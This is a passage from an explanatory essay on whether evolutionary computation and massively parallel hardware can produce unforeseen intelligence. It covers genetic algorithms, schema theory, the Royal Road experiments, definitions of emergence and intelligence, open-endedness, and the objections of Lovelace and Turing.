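# Can evolution in computers and massively parallel computation produce unforeseen forms of intelligence?

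## Genetic algorithms, parallel machines and what emergence means

Evolutionary computation solves problems by imitating natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, discards the poor ones and breeds variants of the good ones. Massively parallel computation uses thousands of processors or more on one job at the same time. Some researchers have hoped that the two together could produce intelligent behaviour that nobody designed, much as evolution on Earth produced animals that think. Others hold that such a search returns only what its designers put into it, knowingly or not.

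The idea of using evolution in computing is about as old as the electronic computer. Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, recounts how several computer scientists tried evolution as an engineering tool in the 1950s and 1960s. Rechenberg used it to tune the parameters of devices such as airfoils, while Fogel, Owens and Walsh evolved small abstract machines by random mutation. John Holland of the University of Michigan, who invented the genetic algorithm in the 1960s, wanted instead to study adaptation itself and then carry its mechanisms over to computers. By the 1990s, according to Mitchell (1995) in *Genetic Algorithms*, many AI researchers had concluded that the rules underlying intelligence are too complex for anyone to write top-down. They thought it better to program simple rules and let intelligence emerge.

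### The genetic algorithm, step by step

The designer must first find a way to encode every candidate solution as a string of symbols, usually ones and zeros. In one of Mitchell's examples, a robot must cross a room to an exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits can encode each move (forward, backward, left or right), so 200 bits describe a whole route. The designer also needs a fitness function, which scores each candidate. For the robot, the score could be its distance from the exit after the last move, with smaller distances being better.

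After that the program runs a loop, and a toy problem shows what each part of it does. Suppose the task is to find the string of eight bits with the most ones. The answer is obviously 11111111, but the program has no access to that fact. It has only the scores. It starts from four random strings:

| String | Score (number of ones) | Chance of selection at each draw |
|---|---|---|
| A: 11100010 | 4 | 4/12 |
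| B: 01001111 | 5 | 5/12 |
| C: 00010000 | 1 | 1/12 |
| D: 00100100 | 2 | 2/12 |

The average score is 3. The program now draws parents at random, with probability proportional to score. Strings stay available after being drawn, so a good one can be chosen twice. Suppose the draws pair A with B and then B with D, so C leaves no offspring.

For the first pair the program picks a random cutting point, here after the third bit, and swaps everything to the right of it. This is recombination, or crossover. A (111|00010) and B (010|01111) give 11101111, which scores 7, and 01000010, which scores 2. Crossover happens only with a set probability, and in this example the second pair escapes it, so plain copies of B and D go forward. Last comes mutation, a small chance for every bit to flip. Here the first bit of the copy of D flips and 00100100 becomes 10100100. (Mitchell gives 0.001 per bit as an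 example of a mutation rate. At that rate four strings of eight bits would see one flip in about thirty generations, so this one is a stroke of luck.)

The new population is 11101111, 01000010, 01001111 and 10100100, with scores of 7, 2, 5 and 3. The average has risen from 3 to 4.25 and the best score from 5 to 7. Most of the rise in the average came from selection, because the parents drawn (A, B, B and D) already average 4. Crossover only rearranged their 1s, and mutation added a single 1. Crossover produced the string that scores 7 by joining the good left end of A to the good right end of B.

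Losing C, the worst string, also removed the only 1 in the fourth position. Mutation can bring it back, but crossover cannot. In *Genetic Algorithms*, Holland values mutation as insurance against a population so uniform that it cannot evolve further, but he does not expect mutation alone to advance the search much.

The program then replaces the old population with the new one and starts again. According to Mitchell, a run typically lasts from 50 to 500 generations or more, and two runs that start from different random numbers usually differ in detail. A run can be pictured on a fitness landscape, where all possible strings are laid out so that neighbours are one mutation apart and each string's height is its score. The population is a set of points that gradually moves uphill, and it can get stuck on a low hill (a local optimum).

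In real applications the loop stays the same, but the encoding and scoring get harder. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used a genetic algorithm to look for strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always scores more in a single round, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mitchell explains that the last three rounds can have gone in 64 ways, so a strategy needs 64 bits to give a move for each, plus six bits for an imaginary history to use at the start of the game. That makes 2^70 possible strategies, or about 10^21, and Axelrod's population held twenty of them at a time.

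In Holland's account, the runs soon produced tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for tat had won both of Axelrod's tournaments among programs written by people. The runs then produced a better strategy, which exploited opponents who kept cooperating while it defected and reverted to tit for tat against everyone else. Axelrod had written neither strategy into the program.

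### Massively parallel computation

The Connection Machine was the first machine to link massive parallelism with hopes of this kind. W. Daniel Hillis designed it while he was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His book *The Connection Machine* (Hillis, 1985) begins with the wish to build a thinking machine and a puzzle about speed. Hillis estimated that the brain has about 10^10 neurons, each switching at most a thousand times a second, for a total of 10^13 events per second. A large computer of the day had perhaps 10^9 transistors, each able to switch 10^9 times a second, for a total of 10^18. By this count the computer should have been 100,000 times as fast as the brain, yet it could not describe a picture that a person can describe at a glance.

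Hillis granted that part of the trouble was that nobody fully understood the algorithms of thinking. He attributed the rest to the design of conventional computers, in which one processor fetches data from a large, passive memory. He estimated that 97 percent of the silicon was idle at any given moment. Adding memory makes this worse, because the computer spends more of its time moving data back and forth (the "von Neumann bottleneck").

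Hillis's remedy was to give every small piece of memory its own small processor, and to let the programmer change the pattern of connections to suit the problem. For an image of a million points, the machine would have one processor per point. The processors can all average their four neighbours' values at once, so four million additions take the time of four. Hillis mainly wanted to use the machine to retrieve commonsense knowledge, with one processor per concept, and evolution was not part of his original motivation. An earlier paper, *The connection machine* (1984), announced that a machine with 100,000 cells was under construction, and in the thesis the figure is a million. The machine that Hillis's company later sold had up to 65,536 processors, each handling one bit at a time.

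Today a single accelerator (a graphics processor or a similar chip made for neural networks) has thousands of arithmetic units, each far more capable than a Connection Machine cell. The largest clusters link tens of thousands of these chips or more.

Genetic algorithms suit this hardware because scoring, the step that takes the most computation, can be divided among processors. In most problems one candidate's score does not depend on another's, so each processor can score a candidate independently. If scoring a candidate takes one second, scoring 65,536 of them takes about 18 hours on a single processor but one second on 65,536 processors. The processors have to communicate only for selection and crossover, and even that communication can be local. *A genetic algorithm tutorial* (Whitley, 1994) describes two designs for this. In an island model, each processor keeps a small population and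 occasionally exchanges members with the others. In a cellular model, each candidate occupies a point on a grid and mates only with nearby candidates.

This gain is limited, though, because each generation depends on the scores of the one before. More processors allow a larger population, but the generations must still run one after another.

Holland also uses "parallelism" to mean that scoring one string gives information about many families of strings at once. The string 11011001, for example, belongs to the family of all strings that start with 11, to the family of all that start and end with 1, and to many others, so its score gives a little information about each of them. He called this implicit parallelism and thought it was the central advantage of genetic algorithms. It does not depend on how many processors the algorithm runs on.

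### Weak and strong emergence

The claim that such a search will produce intelligence nobody designed is a claim about emergence, a word with two very different meanings. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a property of a whole strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the facts about the parts, even in principle, and weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the parts. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) grants that strong emergence is logically possible, but he calls it "uncomfortably like magic" and finds no flourishing research programme that uses it.

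Bedau also defines weak emergence more precisely, without mentioning anyone's expectations. In a system whose parts change according to some rule, a large-scale state is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions (such as the starting state), but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule repeatedly.

His standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway devised. The entire rule is that a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three living neighbours. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off smaller patterns that travel across the grid. Nobody has found a way to tell from the rule alone whether the pattern will grow for ever, except by running it. After 1,103 steps it settles down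 inside a region of 51 by 109 cells.

Bedau means his definition to be about the system and not about human limits, since even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection, from Wilson (2013) among others, that a notion built on what one can and cannot derive is really about knowledge. The R pentomino example lends this some support, because Bedau says that simulation is the only method "as far as anyone knows", which falls short of a proof that no shortcut exists. He does have a proof that no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern in the Game of Life whether it will ever settle, because one can build a universal computer inside the game. The dispute matters little to an engineer, because a result that no one can work out without running the program is unforeseeable in practice either way.

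An unforeseen intelligence that evolved in a computer would have to be emergent only in the weak sense. A program's behavior follows from its code, inputs and random numbers, and anyone who has all of these can run it again and get the same result. Chalmers includes the evolution of intelligence by mutation, recombination and selection among his examples of emergence, and says that in every example the result can be deduced from the lower level, perhaps with great difficulty. Whether an evolved problem solver would also be conscious is a separate question.

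A weakly emergent effect need not be surprising, as one of Bedau's own cases shows. In a model by Norman Packard, simulated agents look for food on a grid and pass on the genes that govern their behaviour. Bedau and his colleagues added a gene that set each agent's own mutation rate. Over many generations the rates settled between about 0.001 and 0.01, where the gene pool is neither frozen nor random and the population gathers food most efficiently. When the experimenters scrambled every agent's behavioural genes at step 333,333, mutation rates rose sharply and later came down again. The program did not specify these changes, and only simulation could show that they would happen, so the effect is weakly emergent. But the experimenters had predicted it from earlier runs with fixed rates.

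### Testing for surprise

*Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) proposed a test for emergence modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. It has three criteria: design, observation and surprise. A designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components. An observer who fully knows this design then describes the behaviour of the whole running system in different terms. The observer must be surprised, meaning that the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to them. The link must remain hard to see on reflection, because people are easily astonished at first.

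Simulated wasps pass the test for emergence. Each wasp uses a lookup table to place bricks based on the bricks around it, and the swarm builds structures strikingly like real nests. A robot programmed to seek walls and avoid obstacles ends up following walls, but it fails the test because anyone who knows those two behaviours can readily predict this.

An obvious objection is that the verdict depends on the observer. Ronald and colleagues accept this and give the best example of it. Simulated birds that follow three simple steering rules will flock, part around an obstacle and rejoin. This was a clear case of emergence in 1987, but they concede that the same simulation may no longer count, because the technique has become routine in computer graphics. Drawing on earlier work by Cariani, they suggest a partial remedy, which is to have experimenters record their expectations before the run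 so that they can't decide afterwards whether the result surprised them.

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, applied the test to robots whose controllers come from simulated evolution, and these robots pass. Wall following, one of the paper's examples, fails the test when an engineer composes it from two parts but passes when evolution produces it, because the engineer then cannot fully explain how the controller does it. Ronald and Sipper also note that the fitness function usually specifies the behaviour the designers want. Designers who asked for wall following are therefore surprised by how the robot does it, and could hardly be surprised that it does.

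This difference matters more for the present question than the strength of anyone's amazement, and it suggests three grades of surprise.

An unforeseen solution is an unexpected answer to a task the designers set, such as Axelrod's strategy for exploiting the gullible. These cases are fairly easy to establish, because the task is fixed and one need only compare the answer with what the designers expected.

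An unforeseen capability is an ability that the designers neither asked for nor expected. Ronald and Sipper mention a modest candidate: neural networks trained to classify patterns handled noise surprisingly well. The burden of proof is heavier here, because someone has to show that the ability was not already in the fitness function or the training material, and that it is not just the requested ability described differently.

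An unforeseen form of intelligence is general problem solving that transfers to new tasks, that nobody designed, and that works in a way nobody anticipated. A program could keep finding surprising answers to one task forever without getting any closer to this, so such answers are not even weak evidence of unforeseen intelligence.

### Measuring an unfamiliar intelligence

The third grade is hard to identify because observers may fail to recognise an unfamiliar way of thinking, or may mistake strangeness for intelligence. Tests made for people are little help with a system that has no language or body. Two definitions of intelligence are meant to avoid assuming a human-like mind.

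Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the first in 2007 under the title *Universal Intelligence*. It defines the intelligence of an agent as the reward it can expect to earn, added up over all environments that a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, treated only as a rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. $E$ is the set of all computable environments that give observations and rewards, with total reward capped at 1, and $\mu$ is any one of them. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The sum, $\Upsilon$, is the agent's intelligence.

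Nothing in the formula refers to brains, language or consciousness, which is its attraction. Its defects are practical, and one of them is serious. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, so one can only approximate the score, and program lengths depend on the programming language one chooses to measure them in. The weighting also has odd effects. Take just two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits and hence weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the first and nothing in the second collects 0.1. An agent that earns 0.4 in both collects 0.0625. The more versatile agent gets the lower score, although versatility is what the third grade of surprise is about. (Over the full set of environments a narrow specialist would lose far more, since it would fail in so many of them.)

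François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues against measuring intelligence by skill. A developer can produce skill at almost any given task by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice, and the score then reflects the developer's effort. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A system gets more credit if the new tasks are harder to generalize to from what it has already met, and less if it needed more prior knowledge and experience to learn them. The definition is neutral about the kind of mind involved, but Chollet's test based on it, a set of coloured-grid puzzles called ARC, is less neutral because it assumes that the solver starts with some basic human notions such as objects and counting.

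This is the more demanding standard for evolved systems. A program that took a million generations to master one game has plenty of skill, but that skill counts for little under Chollet's definition. Its intelligence depends instead on how much practice the finished program needs to learn a game that played no part in its evolution.

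## The case that intelligence can emerge from evolution and scale

### The evolutionary argument

Intelligence has already arisen without a designer, which is the strongest evidence that it can. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher then at Stanford University, argued that this happened more than once. He pointed to octopuses and squid, whose last common ancestor with vertebrates was something like a hydra with a primitive net of nerves. Their line separately evolved large brains, which form a ring around the oesophagus, and image-forming eyes, which have no blind spot. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster inside a corked fishbowl. After probing the bowl and retreating several times, the octopus grips both the bowl and the cork and pulls.

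Moravec's second case is birds. Crows and ravens can perceive up to seven objects without counting, compared with three or four for people. In birds, the harder kinds of learning depend on forebrain areas that mammals do not have. Moravec concluded that intelligence is easier to construct than people sometimes assume. He compared building it to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

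These animals all inherited the neuron, so their intelligence did not evolve entirely independently. They do suggest that, given neurons, selection can produce similar abilities through quite different anatomy. Such intelligence can be hard to foresee, since someone who had studied only mammals would not have expected much problem solving from a brain with so little cortex.

Moravec's other theme was scale. He estimated that the computers used in AI research were about a million times too slow to match the human visual system. He thought the gap could close in ten years, with human equivalence perhaps following in the next decade, but this forecast failed. An unsigned reply to an earlier version of the essay, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), had already expressed doubt that even a billion times more processing power would be enough with the ideas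 then available.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the evolutionary argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, then people can produce human-level AI before long.

Chalmers argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight, engineers, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. He concludes that there will be human-level AI within centuries, unless something such as a disaster or a decision not to build it gets in the way.

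Chalmers added the words about mechanism and miracles to show what a critic must deny. Someone who rejects the first premise must believe that evolution needed supernatural help, a process that machines cannot reproduce, or extraordinary luck. Luck is the most serious of these possibilities, because intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rare it is. A critic could also accept the first premise but argue that evolution's history was too complex for anyone to duplicate. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case, and he concedes that every route to AI, including artificial evolution, had proved surprisingly difficult.

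The argument so far gives no special support to genetic algorithms. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) therefore separate two arguments. The first is that evolution's success shows the problem cannot be extremely hard, so engineers can be expected to solve it by whatever method they like. The second is that genetic algorithms themselves will solve it. This second argument assumes that evolution did not need a freak accident to produce intelligence, and that computers will soon be fast enough to match, within a human timescale, all the selection that produced the human mind. Shulman and Bostrom judged that matching that much selection was far out of reach without enormous gains in efficiency.

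Only the second argument leads to a prediction about unforeseen intelligence. If it is right, a large enough search with a suitable fitness function will produce general problem solvers, and the designers will not need to know how they work. One failed run is weak evidence against this, since a defender can always reply that the search was too small. A fairer test is whether evolved systems keep getting more capable as the search grows, without further design work.

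### Holland's reason for expecting more than blind trial

Searching for a particular 64-bit string by chance alone would be hopeless, because there are 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, possible values. But if the search can get each of the string's eight 8-bit blocks right separately, it has only 8 × 256 = 2,048 possibilities to examine. Moravec used the same reasoning to explain how evolution got from atoms to animals. When a process builds in stages, the effort grows exponentially with the size of each stage but only linearly with the number of stages.

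Holland thought that genetic algorithms work this way without anyone specifying the blocks. He described families of strings with templates called schemas, in which an asterisk stands for either bit. For example, the schema \*1\*0\*\*\*\* covers every eight-bit string with a 1 in second place and a 0 in fourth. Its order is 2, because it fixes two positions. Its defining length, the distance from the first fixed position to the last, is also 2. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) defines a building block as a short, low-order schema with above-average fitness.

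Holland's schema theorem sets a lower limit on how many members of a family one can expect in the next generation. MathWorld's *Holland's Schema Theorem* gives it for the standard algorithm, which picks parents in proportion to their scores and cuts them at a single point:

$$\mathbb{E}[m(H,t+1)] \ \ge\ m(H,t)\,\frac{f(H,t)}{\bar f(t)}\left[1-p_c\,\frac{\delta(H)}{l-1}\right](1-p_m)^{o(H)}$$

The left side is the expected number of strings that match schema $H$ in generation $t+1$. On the right, $m(H,t)$ is the number that match it in generation $t$, $f(H,t)$ is their average score, and $\bar f(t)$ is the average score of the whole population. A pair of parents undergoes crossover with probability $p_c$, and any given bit mutates with probability $p_m$. The strings have length $l$, and the schema has defining length $\delta(H)$ and order $o(H)$. The ratio $f(H,t)/\bar f(t)$ measures how strongly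 selection favours strings that match the schema. The two factors after it account for matching strings that crossover and mutation may break up.

In the eight-bit example, where the score is the number of ones, the four starting strings 11100010, 01001111, 00010000 and 00100100 have an average score of 3. The first two match the pattern \*1\*0\*\*\*\*, and their average score is 4.5, which is 1.5 times the population's. Selection alone should therefore raise the number of matching strings from 2 to 3. Two of the seven possible cutting points fall between the pattern's fixed positions, so with a crossover probability of 0.7, crossover could break the pattern in at most 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2 of the matching strings. With a mutation probability of 0.001, mutation makes almost no difference, because both fixed positions stay unchanged with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. The theorem therefore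 gives an expected number of at least 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.998, or about 2.4, matching strings in the next generation.

The schema \*1\*\*\*\*1\* matches the same two strings, so selection favours it just as much. But five of the seven cutting points fall between its fixed positions, so the guarantee drops to about 1.5 members, fewer than the two it has now. This is why Holland expected the schemas that spread to be short.

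Counting schemas also gives a measure of the implicit parallelism that Holland prized. A single eight-bit string matches 2^8 = 256 schemas. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) reports Holland's theorem that, under suitable conditions, the number of schemas of a given order and length in a population is proportional to the cube of the population's size, so doubling the population would multiply the number of schemas by eight. It also quotes the researcher Schaffer, who in 1987 called this the only known case of a combinatorial explosion working to anyone's advantage.

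The theorem is correct, but it guarantees much less than this because it covers only a single generation. A family grows exponentially if it stays above average by a constant factor, but its success tends to erode that advantage. In the second generation of the same example (11101111, 01000010, 01001111 and 10100100), three strings match \*1\*0\*\*\*\*. Their average score is 4.67, but the population's average has risen to 4.25, so the ratio has fallen from 1.5 to 1.1. After the allowance for crossover, the theorem guarantees only 2.6 members in the next generation, fewer than the current three.

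Another problem in this example is that the growing family has a 0 in fourth place, where the best string has a 1. Selection favoured the family because its members happened to have 1s elsewhere.

The theorem also accounts only for the schemas that crossover destroys. *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks* explains that the result is an inequality because it does not describe precisely how crossover rebuilds schemas. Holland addressed this with the building-block hypothesis, which holds that crossover joins good short schemas into better long ones. *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2007) objects that neither the schema theorem nor Holland's other analyses fully support this hypothesis, and that the field treated it more as an assumption. *An Overview of Schema Theory* replies that critics often attack a much stronger claim, and that the original hypothesis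 is vague enough to have readings that may be true. This is a fair defence of schema theory, but a hypothesis that vague gives little support to the case for evolved intelligence.

### The Royal Road experiments

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) tested the hypothesis in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, using a fitness landscape made of building blocks. A 64-bit string earned 8 points for each of its eight blocks that was all ones, plus 16 for each completed pair of neighbouring blocks, 32 for each completed half and 64 for the whole string. Crossover should have quickly combined the blocks into a complete string.

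Over 50 runs, the genetic algorithm with crossover took an average of 590 generations to find the best string, compared with 1,022 without crossover. A hill climber, which improves a single string by small changes, never found it in the equivalent of 2,000 generations.

When the experimenters removed the rewards for pairs and halves, the average search time fell from 590 generations to 427, although they had expected it to rise. The difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With the rewards in place, the first string to complete a pair scored so well that its descendants took over the population within a few generations. Any zeros in the rest of that string spread along with it, and blocks that other strings had already completed disappeared. Mitchell and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and the 0 in fourth place in the eight-bit example is a small case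 of it.

The next comparison was worse for genetic algorithms. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, used a simpler landscape that rewarded only the eight separate blocks, and tried three kinds of hill climbing on it:

| Method | Average number of strings scored before finding the best one |
|---|---|
| Steepest-ascent and next-ascent hill climbing | Never found within 256,000 |
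| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Idealized genetic algorithm | About 700 (from their formula) |

Random-mutation hill climbing flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the change unless the score falls. The other two hill climbers accept only improvements, so they get stuck because most flips inside an unfinished block leave the score unchanged. The random-mutation method keeps making these neutral changes until it completes a block by chance. It was about ten times as fast as the genetic algorithm, even though the landscape was designed to suit genetic algorithms.

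The last row of the table shows the perfect implicit parallelism Holland had hoped for. The idealized algorithm draws a new random string each time, so every draw tests all eight blocks at once. Whenever a missing block turns up, the algorithm saves it and splices it together with the others. But it needs a list of which blocks to save in advance, which a real search doesn't have. Hitchhiking spoils the real algorithm's parallelism because the strings in the population become too alike to provide independent evidence.

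Mitchell and colleagues then designed a landscape with much gentler selection to reduce hitchhiking. In preliminary runs, the genetic algorithm reached the third of four levels about twice as often as random-mutation hill climbing. Neither method reached the fourth within a million evaluations. Reviewing the whole series in *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest concluded that the building-block hypothesis is not enough to tell which problems suit a genetic algorithm.

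Later mathematical work supports part of Holland's idea. The standard test problem, Jump, has a gap just before the best string, which mutation can cross only by changing k bits at once. Crossover can cross it by combining two strings at the edge of the gap whose wrong bits are in different places. *Achieving Tight O(4^k) Runtime Bounds on Jump_k* (2024) explains that, for small fixed k and strings of n bits, methods that use only mutation take time that grows as n^k, while an earlier result for crossover reduced this to n^(k−1) at the usual mutation rate. With n = 100 and k = 4, that is a million steps instead of a hundred million, ignoring constants. The 2024 paper proves a far better bound of 4^k for a slightly modified algorithm.

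These proofs have limits too. The first, according to *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026), assumed that crossover happens much more rarely than it does in practice. Crossover also uses up the diversity it depends on. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out that this does no harm in Jump, because the successful crossover ends the search. A search for intelligence would have to make many such combinations in a row while keeping enough different strings to combine. Recombination can do far better than blind trial if the population stays varied and the partial solutions fit together, but none of these results shows that intelligence is a problem that meets those conditions.

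### AI-generating algorithms

Newer versions of the case rely less on crossover and more on the choice of what to search for. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposes searching for systems that learn. Most AI research follows what Clune calls the manual approach, in which people identify the parts of an intelligent system and then try to combine them. An AI-generating algorithm would learn automatically how to produce general AI. Clune cites human evolution as a precedent in which a simple algorithm produced general intelligence.

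The proposal has three pillars. The first is to search automatically for a neural network's architecture, or how its parts connect. The second is to search for its learning algorithm, the rule by which it changes with experience. Both are forms of meta-learning, in which an outer search produces systems that then learn for themselves, much as evolution produced brains that learn within a lifetime. The outer search could score each candidate by how well it does on new tasks after a little practice.

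The third pillar is to generate the learning environments automatically. If the tasks are fixed, the outer search has no further goal once its learners have mastered them all, and it may favor learners that suit only those tasks. An algorithm that also generates new tasks can keep them difficult without people having to devise them.

This plan fits the idea of an unforeseen form of intelligence better than Holland's does, because it selects for the ability to learn. If it works, the evolved learners should pick up tasks that played no part in their evolution, and results should improve as the search takes over parts that people used to design. An experimenter can test this by holding some environments back, or by giving the search control of one pillar at a time. It would count against Clune's approach if hand-designed parts kept performing better however much computing the search received.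 Clune claims only that either this approach or hand design could be the first to reach general AI.

### Open-endedness

The third pillar requires a process that never runs out of new challenges. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) go further and claim that any superhuman AI must itself be open-ended. They call a system open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer.

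For example, a system might produce a long series of designs or proofs while an observer tries to predict later ones. Under the definition, the series is novel if an observer who stops learning at some point finds later ones harder and harder to predict. It is learnable if studying more of it improves the observer's predictions. A stream of random digits is not open-ended, because studying more of it does not help. A machine that repeats the same hundred proofs is not open-ended either, because an observer who has seen them all will never be surprised again.

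As in the surprise test of Ronald and colleagues, the result depends on the observer, and Hughes and colleagues choose a human one. But their definition requires the surprise to continue, so a system that astonished everyone once and then levelled off would not meet it. Prediction errors can in principle measure this continuing surprise.

Superhuman intelligence would probably be open-ended, because a system that keeps making discoveries people could not have made will keep surprising them, and they will learn from its discoveries if they can follow them. This makes open-endedness at most a necessary condition for superhuman intelligence. A program that invented ever stranger board games might satisfy the definition of open-endedness and still be unable to do anything else.

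Hughes and colleagues also want to build open-ended systems on foundation models, large networks trained on data from across the internet, so evolution would start with a great deal of human knowledge rather than from nothing. Their claim would be false if an AI became better than people at nearly everything and then stopped producing anything new to human observers.

### Intelligence by merger

Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that intelligence grows when simpler replicators merge into larger ones, whereas in the accounts so far, novelty comes mostly from varying and recombining candidates of the same kind. Biologists call this merging symbiogenesis. The best-known example is Lynn Margulis's proposal that mitochondria, which supply energy to animal and plant cells, descend from free-living bacteria that began living permanently inside other cells.

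In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli ran what were probably the first experiments in simulated evolution, on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments and repeat some of them in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. Barricelli's world was a row of 512 cells, each either empty or holding a whole number, which he thought of as a gene. At each step a number copies itself to a distance equal to its value, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative. For example, a 3 in cell 10 produces another 3 in cell 13.

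On its own, a number only moves along the row, but it multiplies when it lands in a cell that held another number. If cell 13 held a 5 in the previous generation, the 3 makes a second copy of itself in cell 15, five cells from where it started. If two different numbers arrive in the same cell, another rule determines what happens. They might add together to make a new number, or both disappear. Barricelli called these rules norms and tried several of them.

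These rules produced groups of numbers that reproduced as a unit. Some repaired themselves after damage, and some exchanged segments in a way that resembled crossover, which Barricelli had not programmed. Parasites also appeared that could copy themselves only in the presence of a host. Barricelli believed that reproduction and mutation could not start an evolutionary process without symbiosis, partly because one gene with two forms allows only two varieties, while ten such genes joined together allow 2^10 = 1,024.

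None of this amounts to intelligence, as Barricelli realised. He said the genes needed "some toy bricks to play with", and he made competing organisms play a board game called TacTix, with their numbers encoding their strategies. The winner could reproduce, and play improved over the generations. The better strategies may have been unforeseen, but by then Barricelli had chosen the task and was rewarding success at it.

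If Agüera y Arcas is right, large increases in ability should come when replicators join together, and a simulation that prevents this should stall. An experimenter could test this by running the same world with and without mergers, using equal amounts of computing, and then giving the survivors unfamiliar problems. Some later work on how replicators begin is encouraging. For example, in a 2024 study by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, random programs gave rise to self-replicating ones with no fitness function. But Barricelli's results count against the simplest form of the view. When he applied the same norm everywhere, the numbers joined into organisms, but their evolution did not stay open-ended. It lasted longer when he applied different norms in different parts of the row.

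## The case that emergence cannot replace design

### Lovelace's objection

Many sceptics think that every experiment in simulated evolution depends on its designer as Barricelli's TacTix contests did, and that no increase in computing power will change this.

The oldest form of the objection comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) quotes her as saying that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In a genetic algorithm, the orders include the encoding, the fitness function and the rules for making variants. On this view, whatever the algorithm produces follows from those orders, so the credit belongs to the designers.

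Turing thought Lovelace was right about the evidence she had, but did not think that evidence settled what machines could do in general. Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have too.

Turing then took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he worked out what to expect hastily and carelessly. He argued that people who think machines cannot surprise us are assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Elsewhere in the paper he described a small program on the Manchester computer that, given one sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from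 these results to predict what the program would return for a number it had not yet been given.

This refutes the idea that programmers foresee everything their programs will do, but it does little against Lovelace's own claim, which was about originating things. Nobody would credit the Manchester program with a discovery just because its replies were unpredictable. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls Turing's move from originality to surprise peculiar, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021) argues that her point about originality still matters for machines that learn. Turing expected critics to attribute his surprise to a creative act of his own, and he answered that being surprised takes such an act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. That seems true, but it also means that surprise is poor evidence of where a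 new idea came from.

A better reply starts from the words "know how to order". Axelrod knew how to order a search for strategies that score well, but not the strategy that exploits gullible opponents, because he had not thought of it. Turing, who proposed educating a simple "child machine" instead of programming an adult mind, expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. A critic can still insist that the result follows from the orders, but by that standard people may not originate anything either. Turing points out that no one can be certain their original work did not grow out of what they were taught.

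The remaining objection is about how much a machine can produce from what it is given. Turing compares a machine to a piano string, which sounds when a hammer strikes it and then falls silent. He also compares it to an atomic pile. In a small pile, the disturbance from one incoming neutron dies away, but above a critical size it keeps growing. He thought most human minds were below the critical size for ideas and asked whether a machine could be above it, though he admitted that this was not a convincing argument for anything. Axelrod's search behaved like the piano string, since it produced good strategies for one game and none for any other. An unforeseen form of intelligence would have to produce far more than its designers put in.

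### Emergence as an explanation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that calling intelligence an emergent phenomenon, as defenders of evolved intelligence often do, explains nothing. He accepts the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it. Chemistry, for example, arises from interactions between atoms in ways that quantum electrodynamics describes in detail. But people who call intelligence emergent usually offer no such model. They can make no new predictions, and their hypothesis has no internal parts that anyone could change to see what happens.

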